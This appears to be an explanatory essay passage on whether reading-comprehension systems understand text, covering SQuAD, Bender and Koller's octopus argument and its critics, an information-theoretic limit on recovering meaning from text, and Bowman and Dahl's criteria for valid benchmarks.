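Either approach may be hard to extend to all kinds of reading. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) doubted that suitable lists of skills exist for most language tasks, or that they would be thorough enough. The template sets a minimum for stories, but many of SQuAD's encyclopedia paragraphs have no characters with motives. SQuAD's questions are a poor sample of what a reader should grasp from a story, though they represent what people look up in an encyclopedia much better.

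### Can a system be right without understanding?

Neural readers can often answer from part of the text, and distractor sentences can mislead them, so a right answer doesn't prove that a reader used the intended reasoning. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic question of whether understanding consists of good performance or whether performance is only evidence of it.

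They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP searches a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION uses the formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2$, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding is equated with the test score, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. But anyone who cares about how the programs work will probably choose EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

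A better test could settle this without anyone inspecting either program, because only EQUATION can give an answer for a time that isn't in LOOK-UP's table. Similarly, new questions on a reading test reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them.

Researchers can also examine a network's internal representations. A network trained on legal moves in the board game Othello encoded the state of the board. Another network predicted taxi routes well, but its predictions implied a map with impossible streets. Moore, in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, argues that reliable behaviour is necessary for understanding and that internal representations are sufficient. But methods for finding them can be unreliable, and a network may encode information that has no effect on its answers. Chen, Grimm and colleagues point out that we would hesitate to say a person understood Newton's law if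 they kept misapplying it, whatever a brain scan showed.

### Bender and Koller's octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define form as the words themselves and meaning as the relation between those words and what a speaker intends to communicate, usually about something outside language.

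In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can take one person's place. Then the other person asks how to build a coconut catapult, or what to do about a bear. The octopus has never come across coconuts or bears and can't give a useful answer.

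Current chatbots can easily answer both questions, so the example is a poor guide to what language models can do. This is largely because the models have learned from far more text than two people's messages. But this doesn't refute the main argument, since Bender and Koller could reply that a model can give good advice about bears without connecting the word "bear" to any animal.

That reply also makes it hard for any written test to settle the matter. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition rules out understanding in any system that deals only with form. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) notes that Bender and Koller's argument makes no prediction about tasks done entirely in language. SQuAD is such a task, so the argument gives no reason to expect low scores on it, and high scores are not evidence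 against the argument.

Other critics reject the definition. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. People understand "perpetual motion machine" although no such thing can exist. They would also recognise a postage stamp made of glass, because its connection with payment, letters and delivery makes it a stamp. Text contains much information about such relations. Piantadosi and Hill accept that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but not that it lacks all of it.

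Another reply is that people can refer to things they have never encountered. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the mathematician Peano, whom we can talk about because we belong to a community that has long used his name. On this view, a language model may inherit the reference of its words from the people who wrote its training text. It also cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The survey predates ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed.

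More recent work examines whether models' internal structure matches the structure of the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that some researchers see such correspondences as an answer to the octopus argument. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that networks trained separately on different kinds of data organise concepts in similar ways, and concludes that grounding doesn't require explicit sensory experience. Such a match is good evidence that a model has learned how concepts relate. Whether that is enough for meaning depends on which definition of meaning one accepts.

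### How much meaning does text carry?

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, turned part of this dispute into mathematics. Let $M$ be what a speaker means, $U$ the words and $C$ the context, such as who is speaking and what has just happened. If $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, then

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

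The left side is the uncertainty about the meaning for someone who has only the words. On the right, $H(M \mid U, C)$ is the part that remains even with the context, and $I(M; C \mid U)$ is the part that the context removes. If there are $K$ possible meanings, the probability $p$ of recovering the right one from the words alone satisfies

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(K - 1)}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty about an event that has probability $p$.

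Mandarin speakers often leave out pronouns, so a question about chewing gum might mean "do you have any", "does she have any" or "do they have any". If these three meanings are equally likely, the uncertainty is 1.585 bits. The best possible $p$ is then one third, since 1 − (1.585 − 0.918)/1 = 0.333. Someone who is there may know at once which one the speaker means.

Cheng and Cotterell tested this on 904,996 short lines from Chinese television subtitles, about a fifth of which lacked a pronoun. They calculated that the right pronoun could be recovered at most about 93% of the time. A simple rule that used the pronoun if the line had one and otherwise guessed "I" scored 85%, and classifiers using the internal representations of six models did little better. The largest of these models had 14 billion parameters, so stronger models might come closer to the limit.

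A person who read one subtitle without seeing the scene would face the same uncertainty as a machine. This limit matters little for SQuAD, where the passage usually supplies the context needed for the question and people taking the test also see only text. Cheng and Cotterell note that the most capable models no longer learn from text alone, because they are also trained on people's judgements of their answers. Bender and Koller's argument about systems trained only on form therefore doesn't apply directly to these models.

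An earlier paper, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, proves that assertions in text provide indirect clues to meaning that are sometimes enough for a system to work out which expressions mean the same. This is possible in some artificial languages, but in others a system can't do it even with unlimited text.

### Does the score hold beyond the test?

Bowman and Dahl distinguish a task, such as answering questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, from a benchmark, which tests that task with particular questions and a particular scoring method. They set four conditions for a good benchmark:

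- **Validity.** A clearly higher score means that a system is better at the task. The questions must cover the full range of language and skills involved, and no system should be able to approach human scores by exploiting accidental cues.
- **Reliable answers.** The reference answers are correct, and the test handles ambiguous questions properly.
- **Statistical power.** The test is large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
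- **No reward for bias.** A system can't improve its score by relying on harmful stereotypes.

If a benchmark is valid, a clear improvement on it should carry over to any other fair test of the same task on the same kind of text. Programs scored almost as well on the new Wikipedia questions that Miller and colleagues collected as on the original SQuAD questions, but this does not establish that SQuAD is valid. The new questions came from the same procedure and probably contained the same cues, so a program that relied on word overlap could have done well on both sets.

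The much larger drops on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews are evidence against treating a SQuAD score as a measure of reading in general. They don't violate the condition, though, because the posts and reviews are different kinds of text.

Ambiguous questions can make machines look superhuman. Bowman and Dahl ask whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most Americans would say no, but some would say yes. A person gives their own opinion, while a network can learn from the training data which answer is most common. This may have helped programs exceed the human score on SQuAD.

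Tests also need more questions as systems improve. Going from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as going from 80% to 81%, but it's much harder to detect. Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many questions, although the usual formula for the standard error gives a factor of about twelve. At 98%, one standard error on SQuAD's 9,533 test questions is about 0.14 points, more than the 0.1-point improvement. Bowman and Dahl also estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

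Bowman and Dahl argue that keeping only the questions an existing model gets wrong, though cheaper, can make a test less valid. This removes questions about skills the existing model already has, so a new model could lack those skills and still score well.

### The case for judging by behaviour

Teachers can't observe understanding directly, so they ask questions and conclude that a pupil has understood if the answers stay correct when the questions change. In 2013 Chris Burges, who helped create MCTest, proposed a similar standard for machines, under which a machine comprehends a passage if it can acceptably answer any question about it that most native speakers can answer. This is much stricter than a high SQuAD score because it covers every such question, not just the ones crowdworkers wrote.

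We can infer a lot about a person from a few answers because we know which abilities usually accompany them. Chen, Grimm and colleagues use the American bar exam as an example. A high score suggests that a law graduate can apply the law to new cases, but GPT-4's score in the top 10% may not show the same ability. Researchers therefore have to test machines directly for many abilities that they would take for granted in a person.

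Models released in 2026 have passed more of these tests than the neural readers of 2018 had. The best ones do well on both SQuAD and BrowseComp. A model could answer many SQuAD questions by matching words from the question, but not many BrowseComp questions, which require it to find the evidence on the web first. It's therefore no longer plausible that the best systems only match words, though they still make mistakes that a careful human reader wouldn't.

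Understanding also comes in degrees. Piantadosi and Hill point out that people had a meaningful concept of water before anyone knew it was H₂O, and that the discovery enriched it. Similarly, the simplified Attentive Reader that Danqi Chen and others trained on CNN articles had learned something about meaning, since it could recognise paraphrases, although it rarely had to combine information from several sentences. Asking only whether a system understands leaves out such partial abilities.

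Methods developed on these benchmarks also proved useful elsewhere. Later systems such as RAG kept DrQA's separate steps of finding a text and using it to answer, and attention is central to current language models. This is good evidence that the tests helped researchers choose better designs. It is weaker evidence that they measured understanding, because even a test made of random strings ranked non-pretrained readers in much the same order as SQuAD did.
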